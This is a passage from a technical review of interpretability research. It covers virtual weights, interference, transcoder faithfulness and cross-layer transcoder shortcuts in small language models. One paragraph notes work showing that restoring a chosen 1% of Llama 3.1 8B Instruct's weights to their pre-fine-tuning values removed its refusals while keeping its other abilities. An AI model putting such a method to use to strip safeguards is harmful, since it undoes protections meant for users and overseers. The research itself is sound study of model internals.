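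The check applies to tokens, not connections, so those percentages don't estimate how many virtual weights are real. A token passes if it activates the feature by any route, even one unrelated to the weight used to select it. A token can also fail when the connection is real but needs some context to have an effect. One Gemma-2-2B feature is active on Python code that draws plots, and has a strong connection from a feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted". These words don't activate the plotting-code feature by themselves, so WeightLens discards them and keeps "receptor", which does activate it. Like TWERA, the check can't detect inhibition, because it only looks for tokens that activate a feature.

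## Evidence from removing single weights in a small trained transformer

Statistics about which features are active together can show that a connection was never used, but not whether a connection that was used helped or hurt the model's predictions. Deleting only that connection and measuring whether the loss rises or falls can test this. Olah and colleagues did this in their toy models, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports the same test in a transformer trained on ordinary text. As far as Turner, Wu and Batson, who wrote that paper, know, nobody had previously demonstrated an interference weight inside a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss.

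### A transformer written out as 331 million weights

Turner and colleagues chose a very small model because their most accurate measurements take a lot of computation. It has 2.9 million parameters, with one attention layer of four heads and one MLP layer of 1,024 neurons. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions, its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and it reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. They trained it on openly licensed text, filtered for English and code.

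The model has no normalisation, so it avoids the changing denominator that makes virtual weights inexact in most language models. A transcoder with 4,096 features replaces the MLP layer. On each token, the researchers add back the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's, so the model with the transcoder gives the same outputs as the original. They don't score this correction because it belongs to no single weight, so the analysis leaves out any part of the MLP's computation that the transcoder missed.

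The model's inputs are the 4,096 tokens and the 1,024 positions, because it adds a fixed vector for each position to the token's embedding. With inputs, features and logits as the endpoints, every connection falls into one of six families:

| Family | What each weight links | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens → Logits | An input directly to a logit | 21.0 million |
| Tokens → Features | An input directly to a feature | 21.0 million |
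| Features → Logits | A feature to a logit | 16.8 million |
| Tokens → OV → Logits | An input to a logit, through one head | 83.9 million |
| Tokens → OV → Features | An input to a feature, through one head | 83.9 million |
| QK | Two inputs that together change one head's attention score | 104.9 million |

That makes about 331 million weights, all computed from the same 2.9 million parameters. The token "IN", for example, has 4,096 direct weights to logits, but its embedding has only 256 numbers. Each logit also has only 256 numbers, which it uses for every input. Training can't lower one of these weights without changing many others, so a harmful weight may persist because the same parameters also produce helpful ones.

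For the same reason, one can remove a single virtual weight only from the expanded model, not by editing the original parameters. Older pruning methods such as Optimal Brain Damage rank weights by a similar estimate, but they delete the network's actual parameters.

### How much a weight changes the predictions

Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether it improves or worsens them. It estimates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the predictions with and without the weight. Calculating this exactly for every weight would take far too long, so Turner and colleagues use half the variance of what the weight adds to the logits, weighting each logit by its token's predicted probability. Variance is suitable because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, and the variance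 of an equal addition is zero.

A weight into a logit adds to that logit only. If the weight is w and the source's activation is s, it adds sw. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the logit's token. The addition is then sw with probability p and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of (sw)² × p(1 − p). Halving this and averaging over text gives:

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)]

When the source is a token, s is 1 wherever that token is the current one and 0 elsewhere. When the source is a feature, s is the feature's activation. When the path runs through an attention head, s is the head's total attention to the token.

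A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if its target is implausible whenever its source is active. The average in the formula doesn't depend on w, so the researchers could compute the averages for all pairs in a single pass over the text, then multiply each by ½w². They used about 537 million tokens from the training corpus, over five times as many as they had trained the model on.

For a weight into a feature, they first calculate how much removing the weight changes the feature's activation, then how much that change affects the logits. Because they recalculate the activation instead of assuming that the target is active, they capture the inhibition that ERA and TWERA miss. In the earlier invented example, removing the inhibitor's weight of −2 raises its target's activation from 0 to 4, so the weight counts as effective if the target affects the output. Across the whole model,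 negative weights account for about 30% of the summed effectiveness.

QK weights need more approximation. Suppose a head gives half its attention to one position, and a QK weight contributes 1 to that position's attention score. Removing the weight lowers the attention to about 0.27, and the other positions gain what it loses. This shift matters only to the extent that the head would carry different information from those positions. The formula for QK weights assumes that the shift turns no features on or off, and it treats repeated uses of the same token in a text as independent. The formula's results are less exact than those for other weights, and QK weights make up almost a third of the total.

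### Whether the change is an improvement

A weight can change the predictions a great deal and make them worse. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss from removing the weight, so a negative value means the model does better without it. The loss on each token, in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

For weights into logits, Turner and colleagues derive helpfulness exactly. Removing the weight lowers one logit by sw. The softmax divides by a sum over all the logits, and that sum is now smaller or larger by a factor of 1 − p(1 − e^(−sw)). The loss changes by the logarithm of this factor. If the logit belongs to the correct token, the loss also rises by sw, because the correct answer has lost that much support:

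helpfulness = E[log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + (sw if the logit's token is correct, otherwise 0)]

In a hypothetical example, two weights have sources that both have an activation of 1. The large weight goes to a token to which the model assigns a probability near zero, and the small one goes to a plausible token.

| | w = 3, p = 0.00001 | w = 1, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.000045 | 0.08 |
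| Change in loss on removal, token wrong | −0.0000095 | −0.135 |
| Change in loss on removal, token correct | +3.0 | +0.865 |
| Helpful if the token is correct more often than | 3 times in a million | 13.5% of the time |

The second weight is a third of the size of the first but about 1,800 times as effective. Whether it improves the model's predictions depends on the text. The model gives the token a probability of 20% with the weight and about 8.4% without it. If the token comes next 10% of the time, the model's predictions are more accurate without the weight, although the weight is just as effective.

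If the token comes next exactly 20% of the time, as the model predicts, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.065 nats on average. This increase equals the exact KL divergence, which the effectiveness formula estimates at 0.08. No change can lower the average loss of a model whose predictions are exactly right, so a weight can be harmful only where the model's probabilities are wrong. This is a reason to expect that the most effective weights in a reasonably accurate model will mostly be helpful.

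There is no such formula for weights outside the three families that end in logits, so measuring their helpfulness means removing each weight and running the model again. The results are also noisy, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. Even weights that clearly help on average often hurt over a batch of 16,384 tokens. The researchers measured helpfulness for the weights in their worked examples and, over a billion tokens, for random samples of the rest.

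### A large weight that nothing in the training text supports

The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The last input token is "IN", and three paths lead from it to the logits. The direct path adds most to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". "E" scores fairly high on all three paths without ranking first on any, so it has the highest total.

The largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit goes to "utions". In the model's entire training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so any change this weight makes to a prediction there makes it worse. The change is rarely large, because the other paths keep "utions" improbable. The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, and all the top continuations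 were in capitals and pronounceable. The top of the ranking by helpfulness was largely the same.

This is better evidence of interference than the unused connections in the 18-layer model of Ameisen and colleagues, because Turner and colleagues checked all of the model's training text, and the endpoints, a token and a logit, don't come from dictionary learning. Some of the largest direct weights from tokens to logits in this model correspond to nothing in the text, even though such weights should reflect which tokens tend to follow which.

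The direct weights from "IN" are roughly normally distributed, and the median is about a third of the largest. Their effectiveness varies over ten orders of magnitude, with a median 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. Effectiveness therefore separates these weights much better than size does, although its distribution has no gap that would naturally divide effective weights from ineffective ones.

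### When size is a good guide, and when effectiveness is not enough

For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were the right ones to look at, since ranking the weights by effectiveness gives nearly the same list. These weights are helpful, and they lead to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. The feature's strongest negative weights suppress tokens in the Latin alphabet, such as " European" and " fran".

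A feature for the ends of words in European languages, especially French, is a harder case. Its largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script and are both ineffective and harmful. Ranking by effectiveness moves these weights down, but other harmful weights remain near the top, among helpful ones. Under the formulas, a weight is effective if it changes the probability of a plausible token, and harmful if the token is correct less often than the weight leads the model to predict. The ranking can therefore filter out Arabic tokens, which the model already gives low probability after a French word, but leave French continuations that are plausible but wrong.

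### A correct weight that misleads about the net effect

The last worked example is a feature that is strongly active only on newline tokens, with much weaker activity on some other whitespace. Its 50 strongest activations all come from repeated declarations in code, of the kind common in Java and TypeScript. The largest positive direct weights come from positions, which suggests that the feature depends on how far into the text a token is. The newline token has only a weak positive weight, although one would expect a large one, and other whitespace tokens have the strongest negative weights.

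Position contributes little to activating the feature. It reaches the feature both directly and through the attention heads, and Turner and colleagues compared these two inputs across 271 stretches of text. Each additional unit of direct input came with 0.993 units less through attention (r² = 0.912), so their sum was nearly constant. Even at its largest, this sum was only about 30% of the input required to activate the feature.

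On any prompt, the direct weights from position give exactly what position adds to the feature's input through the direct path. But the heads cancel almost all of this effect, so someone who read only the direct path would wrongly conclude that position strongly affects the feature.

Attention to earlier tokens typical of code, such as "public" and ");", activates the feature. Newlines and other whitespace receive similar amounts of input from attention, and the negative direct weights keep the feature inactive on the other whitespace. Suppose the feature needs an input of 4 and attention supplies 5. A newline with a direct weight of 0.2 brings the total to 5.2, so the feature is active, while a space with a direct weight of −3 brings it down to 2, so the feature is inactive. The researchers found this by looking at the most effective weights, those from whitespace tokens and the newline.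 The newline feature therefore responds to newlines mainly because other tokens inhibit it, which is easy to miss when looking for a feature's strongest positive inputs.

The ranking may also partly reflect frequency. Effectiveness is an average over all tokens, and each position occurs only once in every 1,024 tokens, while newlines are common in code. A position could score low because its effect is small or just because it seldom occurs.

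### The most effective weights are nearly all helpful

To find out how typical these examples are, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six families. They deliberately included many from the extremes of effectiveness, which a random sample would mostly miss. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range, but only helpful weights remained at the top. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. When the researchers ranked the same weights by size, this gap was smaller, and some families had no gap.

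The researchers find this intuitive, since training pushes strongly to get the most consequential weights right and only weakly to correct weights that barely affect the output. In a separate random sample of 7,765 weights, the helpful effects added up to about 13 times the harmful ones.

In this model, connections at the very top of the effectiveness ranking are safe to interpret. Lower down, the score shows only that a connection does something. A researcher would also have to measure its helpfulness to know whether what it does is useful.

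### Removing most of the weights at once

If most weights are ineffective, one should be able to remove them together and still have a working model. Turner and colleagues removed weights from the expanded model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had kept aside:

| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
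| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

The full model has a loss of 3.38, and guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens would give 8.32. Removing 70% of the weights therefore undoes about 0.2% of the improvement from training, and removing 85% undoes about 1.4%. Removing weights in order of size raised the loss much more at every level.

The remaining weights probably still include a lot of interference, because the cut-off for removing 85% of weights is an effectiveness of only about 0.0000000008 nats. The large invented weight, which goes to a token with a probability of 0.00001, would stay above that cut-off even if its source were active on just one token in 10,000.

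Size was the better guide only for negative weights from features to logits, probably because the effectiveness formula uses the token's probability with the weight in place. Suppose a feature with an activation of 1 and a weight of −5 reduces a token's probability to 0.1%. Removing the weight would raise the probability to about 13%, and the exact KL divergence is 0.13 nats. The formula gives only 0.012 because it uses the 0.1% probability. For weights into features, the researchers avoid this kind of error by recalculating the activation, but they use the simpler formula for weights into logits.

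Even the most heavily pruned model in the table has about 17 times as many weights as the original has parameters. Keeping only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original has parameters, badly damaged the model's performance.

### How many weights are helpful

A better score than effectiveness might allow more pruning. Helpfulness is the obvious candidate because it directly measures how much worse the model performs without a given weight. Measuring it for all 331 million weights would have taken too much compute, so Turner and colleagues used the random sample of 7,765 to estimate how many weights would remain after pruning by helpfulness.

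In that sample, 47.6% of the weights had positive average helpfulness, which would be about 158 million weights across the whole model. Many of these averages could be due to chance, but even after the researchers excluded the uncertain ones, tens of percent of all weights remained. They conclude that no way of scoring single weights is likely to prune the model much further than effectiveness does.

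A count of every helpful weight can include weights with negligible effects, because with a billion tokens of data even those effects can be statistically significant. If the model's improvement over guessing were spread evenly over all the weights, each would account for about 0.000000015 nats. The researchers therefore also ranked the sampled weights by helpfulness and added up their effects. The top 2.43% accounted for 90% of the total helpfulness, and the top 13.6% for 99%. In the whole model, those shares would be about 8 million and 45 million weights.

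Eight million weights would be less than three times the number of parameters in the original model, and if each weight had a clear meaning, they might well be easier to understand than those parameters. But the estimate is rough, because 2.43% of the sample is fewer than 200 weights. A random sample of this size can also miss the rarest and most important weights, in which case the helpfulness is even more concentrated than it appears.

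Nobody tested removing the other 97.57%. The total assumes that the effects of single weights can be added up, and the toy models showed that they can't always be. If one weight adds 2 to a feature's input and another subtracts 2, removing either changes the input by 2, so both may look important, but removing both changes nothing. The position inputs to the newline feature nearly cancel in this way. Backup connections cause the opposite error, since two weights that do the same job can each look unnecessary while the other is present.

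This also weakens the argument that no better score exists. Arora and colleagues outperformed TWERA in the toy model by learning jointly which weights to keep, and their method also works on larger models in a different setting. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, they found that restoring a particular 1% of the weights to their values before fine-tuning stopped the model from refusing requests and left its other abilities intact. The result shows that one can choose weights jointly on a realistic scale. It doesn't show that a general description of a model could be equally small, because those weights are ordinary parameters chosen for their effect on one behaviour.

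### One small model and one body of text

All these numbers come from a single tiny model, which is their clearest limitation. Turner and colleagues trained it on about 98 million tokens, with no repetition, and its loss was still falling when they stopped. Further training might have weakened the connection from "IN" to "utions", which was only ever harmful. It might also have added more circuits and created new interference. In the toy models, interference weights changed in character between early stopping and full training, which gives some reason for caution.

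The model also has only one layer, so no later layer can correct a bad contribution from the MLP or build on it. In a deeper model, a weight between two features can affect the output through many later features, and estimating its effectiveness would mean following all of them. The researchers say that their measures may be useful for studying effects on logits in other settings but don't scale well to other connections in the largest models. For those connections, they still expect to need substitutes that take less compute, such as ERA and TWERA. In this model, effectiveness gave quite similar results to a modified version of ERA, which is mildly encouraging for the substitutes.

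Like TWERA, both measures also depend on the text. Some of the harmful weights might be helpful if the same model, trained on this mixture of English and code, were used only on French novels.

In this model, removing 85% of the weights should keep even very rare connections if their effects are strong. The small invented weight, for example, has an effectiveness of 0.08 when its source is active, and it would be kept as long as its source was active more than about once in 100 million tokens.

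### Why removing interference may not make a model readable

Turner and colleagues had hoped that removing the interference would leave a sparse model that a person could read. They think the main obstacle is their choice of basis, meaning the units between which they calculate the weights. The same computation can need very many weights in one basis and very few in another.

They suggest that the model may sort tokens into groups, such as languages or parts of speech, and follow simple rules about the groups. For example, tokens that end a word might lead to tokens that begin a new one. Suppose 1,000 tokens end words and 2,000 begin them. In a basis of single tokens, this rule takes 2 million weights, one for each pair. With one extra unit for "a word has just ended", it takes 3,000 weights, with 1,000 going into the unit and 2,000 coming out. All of the 2 million weights may be helpful,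 so no filter for interference would remove them, even though together they express only one rule.

The features and heads are also imperfect units. Several of the transcoder's features are polysemantic, and the researchers expect that the four attention heads are too. A better transcoder might reduce the number of weights, but it wouldn't affect the direct weights from tokens to logits. Large interference weights appear there even though tokens and logits are already as clear as units can be.

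Individual neurons may be a better basis than researchers had assumed. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued that most neurons have one main meaning. He judged this true of about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, he also claims that larger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. If so, studying a tiny model makes finding good units look harder than it is. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that understanding some of what a neuron does is far from a complete picture. Even neurons with a single meaning would share the residual stream, so the virtual weights between them could still contain interference.

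Another approach starts from the parameters instead of the activations. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) study the learned structure of the parameters in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. An earlier method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, splits a network's parameters into components that add up to the original, with only a few needed on any one input. In toy networks, it recovered the mechanisms that researchers had built in. But according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has tested whether it separates intended connections from interference when the interference is known. The method also assumes that mechanisms add up in the parameters, which Olah and colleagues dispute. Turner and colleagues expect that virtual weights between these parameter components would contain interference too.

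They see effectiveness and helpfulness partly as a way to compare these alternatives. In a good basis, one could discard most weights as ineffective or harmful and interpret the few that remained. The softmax would still make the attention to each token depend on the other tokens' scores, and a reader would have to work out how the remaining paths combine on a particular text.

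## Evidence from interventions on the original model

Turner and colleagues removed weights from a model in which a transcoder replaced the MLP layer. A virtual weight between transcoder features belongs to this kind of replacement model, and it describes the original model only if the two compute their outputs in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues test this mechanistic faithfulness by changing a feature and checking whether the downstream effects in the original match those in the replacement.

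### The right answers from a different computation

Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with zero error on its training data might have learned a different function from the original's, in which case its errors would appear only on unfamiliar inputs. Olah (2025) constructs a simple example of this in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*.

The original network in Olah's example takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It uses one neuron for each number's positive values and another for its negative values, so no number affects another's output. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs copies of a single list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activates on this list and outputs all three 1s at once,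 while the features for the three separate numbers shifted to be inactive on it. Training favours this solution because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three.

Suppose, to simplify, that the extra feature has an activation of max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds it to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated list, the activation is 1 and all three outputs are correct. If x₁ rises to 1.1, only the first output of the original model changes, but all three of the transcoder's outputs rise to 1.1, assuming its other features stay inactive. The transcoder has connections from x₁ to the second and third outputs that the original lacks, even though its error on the repeated list is zero.

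Olah describes the note as very preliminary. He thinks language models probably memorise some data, in which case a feature like this could be accurate. A transcoder can also diverge only so far, because it has to reproduce the output of every layer and not just the model's final answer. He compares this to sorting algorithms. If two of them must have the same memory contents after every step, they are probably the same algorithm.

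Matching the activations at every layer doesn't guarantee that replacement layers will work alongside the original ones. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains sparse components that make a base model imitate a reasoning model, then replaces some of the reasoning model's layers with the imitations. Without one training term, the bridging loss, the internal activations still matched closely, but predictions after a partial swap were substantially worse. With it, predictions improved steadily as more of the original layers were kept, which suggests that each imitation layer performs its own function without needing later ones to correct its errors.

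Similar final outputs are even weaker evidence. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1 schnell with transcoders, and the resulting images keep the original's composition and style but differ in fine details. The paper concludes from this that the transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis. The images show that little information is lost, but a network could produce the same images through different steps.

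### Making the same change in both models

In most of their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues changed a group of related features in the original model and kept its attention patterns fixed. For 36+59, they reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6. The "6 + 9" and "ends in 5" features weakened, the features for sums near 92 stayed mostly intact, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98, whose last digit matches that of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, when the same reasoning would give 92, and they warn against reading too much into the digits.

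These experiments support the separate paths in the graph, but they are coarse. The researchers usually changed several features together, checked only the direction of the effects, and used whichever range of layers had the largest effect. To change the output, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values rather than to zero. They suspect this was necessary because their interventions capture each mechanism only partly.

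They also ran two broader tests. In the first, they removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how downstream features changed in the original model. They compared these changes with the graph's value for the influence of each feature on another, which combines all the paths between them. The average Spearman correlation was 0.72, on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how well two rankings agree, so the graph was a fairly good guide to which features would respond most. But both quantities ignore signs, so the result doesn't show how often the graph correctly indicates whether one feature excites or suppresses another.

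When a feature was removed, its influence along all paths also predicted the change in the model's output better than its direct edge to the output did. A feature's direct weights alone can therefore be a misleading measure of its importance.

The second test compared the local replacement model as a whole with the original. The researchers made the same change to both models, with attention frozen in both, and compared the resulting changes in activations at each later layer. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised mean squared error was about 0.4, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the error from predicting no change. With a cosine similarity of 0.8, the error is at least 0.36 however the changes are scaled, so at this layer the replacement model gets the size of the change roughly right and most of the error is in its direction. In a more detailed breakdown,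 for changes to upstream features, the similarity was between 60% and 80%.

The discrepancy grew over later layers. The directions diverged gradually, but the sizes could become very inaccurate, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. In the original model, a change that lengthens the residual stream vector also raises the normalisation denominator, which dampens the change, but the local replacement model keeps the old denominator. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar accuracy in direction, so the problem isn't specific to the cross-layer design.

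Both tests use single prompts, and the graphs also include whatever the attention heads carried on each one, so the correlation of 0.72 between influence and effect does not measure how accurate virtual weights are across inputs. The growing discrepancy is more directly relevant. If a chain of effects becomes unreliable after several layers even on the prompt the model was fitted to, there is little reason to trust a similar chain of virtual weights on unexamined prompts.

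### Why direct effects nearly always pass

Suppose the virtual weight from a source to a target is 1.1. To raise the source's activation by 2, a researcher adds twice its decoder vectors to the residual stream. Ignoring normalisation, this raises the target's input by 2.2. This is the same calculation that gave the virtual weight, so the result would match the weight for two features that never occur together, or even for random vectors.

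Ameisen and colleagues point out that in their own experiments, an intervention is nearly guaranteed to confirm a direct effect once attention is frozen. Confirmation is certain if the change extends up to the layer where the target reads the residual stream. If the change stops earlier, it can affect the MLP layers in between, which can alter the result.

Ameisen and colleagues set out to check whether suppressing a feature has the downstream effects that the graph predicts. Suppose the graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a certain word. Suppressing A automatically lowers B's input. But B exists only in the transcoder, and the original model has a layer of neurons in its place. C will weaken as predicted only if those neurons respond to the altered residual stream by writing less of what B's decoder vectors contain.

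A virtual weight is only a direct effect, so measuring its target's input in the original model can't validate it. An interference weight would pass the same test. An intervention can show whether the features at either end of the weight correspond to real steps in the original model. The 0.72 correlation also covers targets that the source feeds directly, so some of that agreement was guaranteed by construction.

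A more direct test of a transcoder's features is to compare how the original layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in their inputs. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes per unit of change in each input. In Olah's example, the original layer's Jacobian on the repeated list is diagonal because each number affects only its own output, while the transcoder's has entries linking all three numbers. When he penalised the difference between the two Jacobians during training, the memorising feature disappeared, although some of the other features remained slightly inaccurate. He doesn't think a perfect match is the right goal for language models, because superposition probably blurs their Jacobians.

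Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how closely the Jacobians of six open transcoders trained on Google's Gemma 3 models matched those of the original models. In late layers, the transcoders' cosine similarity to the original was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than that of a sparse selection of the model's own neurons. Features that closely copy single neurons accounted for nearly all of the transcoders' similarity in these layers. The other features contributed only around 0.1, except in the last few layers. Those other features are the main reason to prefer a transcoder to neurons, but the virtual weights between them have the weakest support by this measure.

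### Circuits that skip steps

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) weaken the safeguard that Olah describes. Because a CLT feature at layer 1 can write part of the output of layer 10, the CLT can reproduce a result from a late layer without the intermediate steps the original model used to reach it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that training rewards such shortcuts.

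The main demonstration is a two-layer network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It has four inputs, each either 1 or −1, and should output 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer compares the inputs:

e = max(0, a − b − 1), f = max(0, b − a − 1), g = max(0, c − d − 1), h = max(0, d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1 and the other is 0. If they are equal, both are 0. The second layer combines the two comparisons:

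output = max(0, e + f + g + h − 1)

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly with eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of the eight each activate for one of the four inputs that should give a 1, and write that answer directly. The original model computes the answer in two steps, but the CLT replaced them with a lookup table. Ordinary transcoders were just as accurate, but their second-layer features read e, f, g and h, as the original model does.

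If we erase e, f, g and h from the residual stream between the layers, the original model can no longer output a 1. The CLT's answer would not change, because its first-layer features already determine the second layer's output. The CLT's virtual weights contain no connection from the comparisons to the final answer, although the original model's second layer depends only on those comparisons.

The sparsity penalty helps explain this. It depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating a feature's decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 at each of four layers, the concatenated vector has length 2, the square root of 4. Four separate features that each write one such vector have a combined length of 4. At equal activations, and before the penalty levels off, the single feature therefore incurs half the penalty of the four separate features. *Weight sparse circuits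 may be interpretable yet unfaithful* argues that pressure for small circuits can also mislead when circuits are found by pruning.

In language models the evidence is less direct, because nobody knows the true circuits. The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 Small. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the ordinary transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers, while the ordinary transcoders' contribution built up steadily with depth. Both results fit the theory, but they would also fit a CLT that correctly merges information the model keeps repeating, which would also put that information in early layers.

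The researchers' most detailed case is Gemma-2-2B's prediction of "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. In the graph from the ordinary transcoders, general features for lists of present-tense verbs combine with features for forms of "sell". The CLT graph had no counterpart to the verb-list features and looked like pure memorisation. The verb-list features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up.

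The new prompts are good evidence that the verb-list features respond to something general. The suppression experiment is weaker evidence, because the features sit in layers 22 and 25, at or near the end of the model, where their effect on the output is mostly direct and therefore almost guaranteed. The researchers acknowledge that the model might use a lookup table here, in which case the CLT would be right and the intermediate step would be an artifact of the ordinary transcoders.

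Early readers disagreed about how much the toy result matters. One cared about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, so he wanted to see inputs on which the CLT gives the wrong output and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. For example, one of the lookup features might compute max(0, a − b + c − d − 3), which is 1 on the input it should recognise and 0 on the other 15. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the original model has e = 2 and outputs 1, even though c and d are equal. The lookup feature outputs 0, and so would three others built the same way.

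The researchers liked the suggestion but thought faithfulness requires more than matching outputs. Two programs can both multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, so their answers can't show which method each uses. I think the stricter standard is right for global weights, because a virtual weight is a claim about a connection inside the model. A wrong connection would mislead anyone who used it to try to change the model's behaviour, even if the outputs had always matched.

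Another reader asked whether the missing steps matter when a single layer could compute the same function, and suggested that the CLT had only missed one feature in the licence example. The researchers replied that the real circuit has two steps, and that they expect the penalty to cause such omissions systematically. They had proposed penalising each layer's decoder vector separately, but had not tried it. A third reader had trained CLTs on Qwen 3 with such a penalty and saw little difference in how the active features were spread across layers. This informal result casts some doubt on whether the proposed change would help, and perhaps on how much of the imbalance the original penalty explains.

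### When merging steps makes a circuit clearer

Merging steps also makes cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) useful. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path from the input to the prediction had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. Long paths are harder to read. Ameisen and colleagues point out that they are also fragile, because one missing feature can prevent a researcher from tracing the path further back.

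Some repetition may also serve to preserve information. In many models, the residual stream vector grows steadily longer from layer to layer, and normalisation then shrinks everything written earlier, so the model has to keep amplifying any information that later layers use. If the seven Copenhagen features in the ordinary transcoders' graph only keep the same information readable, replacing them with a single feature that writes to many layers loses little.

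But that graph also contained the Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other. A virtual weight can run only from an earlier layer to a later one, and the CLT's Copenhagen features were all at layer 1, so no virtual weight could represent Denmark strengthening Copenhagen. If Denmark does strengthen Copenhagen in the original model, suppressing Denmark in the middle layers should weaken the later Copenhagen signal, but the CLT predicts no such effect. Ameisen and colleagues say the CLT is unfaithful to the extent that the original model works this way.

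The critics of CLTs suggest telling the two cases apart by blocking what an earlier layer passes to a later one. The behaviour should stay intact if several layers only amplify one signal, and break if the later layer turns that signal into something new.

### A mechanism that was already known

Researchers can also check a CLT by applying it to a behaviour already explained by other means, such as how GPT-2 Small completes a range of years. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien intervened on the model and found MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. Dunefsky and colleagues later studied the same behaviour with ordinary transcoders.

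Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used a CLT with about 590,000 features. The researchers chose the most influential features from the graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They then calculated how much each feature promoted every possible end year on about 100 prompts with different starting years. Several features clearly favoured larger numbers, and in ordinary text they were active just before the larger numbers in a sequence. Others had no obvious counterpart in the earlier study. One of these promoted even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it was active on the "and" in "pros and cons".

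The most influential feature promoted end years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it favoured 62 even after 90. Goodfire found this puzzling, but it follows from the method. A feature's contribution to each end year is its activation times a fixed virtual weight to that year's token. A different starting year can change the activation, but this scales all the contributions equally, so the feature promotes the same end years whenever it is active.

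To handle every starting year, the model needs different features to be active for different years. The CLT has some features like this, including one that contributed only for starting years from 6 to 14 and another that contributed only for 11. Goodfire says such narrow features look more like lookups for special cases than the neurons in the earlier study did. They could be shortcuts of the kind the critics describe, or they could, as Goodfire suggests, result from choosing features from a single prompt.

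The replication shows that a CLT can find relevant parts of a known mechanism without the laborious experiments of the original study. However, Goodfire only calculated the features' direct contributions to the output. It did not test them with interventions, such as removing a feature to see how the model's output changes.

### Repeating an intervention on other models

A proper test of a global weight would be to predict a downstream effect from the virtual weights alone, then change the source in the original model on many prompts, including some where the target is normally inactive. Ameisen and colleagues instead start their experiments from the graph of a particular prompt. A 2026 study does at least repeat one well-known intervention across several models and transcoders.

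The intervention comes from Anthropic's work on how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming poetry. At one token position at a time, the researchers suppressed features for the word the model seemed to be planning as its rhyme and added features for another word. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tried the same design in seven set-ups, using four small open models and six open CLTs. In every set-up, the intervention had an effect at only one position, where the measured value rose by a factor of between 3.8 and 10 million. But only two of the seven set-ups showed redirection in the sense of the original experiment, which reported a figure of 70%.

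In six set-ups, the effective position was the last token of the prompt. Most of these prompts ended just before the rhyming word, so the features could act directly on the next prediction. An effect there is almost guaranteed, so it is little evidence of whether the model had planned the word in advance. The new study used different models and transcoders from the original and ended its prompts at different places, so the five failures don't refute the result for Haiku. But they show that finding the one position where features affect the output is much easier than using those features to control what the model writes.

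## Evidence from models trained to have few connections

Turner and colleagues could remove most of their model's virtual weights, but tens of millions remained for a single layer. Researchers have tried training for few connections from the start instead of sorting the weights afterwards. They have done this with replacement models, whole language models, and the parameters of an already trained model.

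### Masking or penalising connections between features

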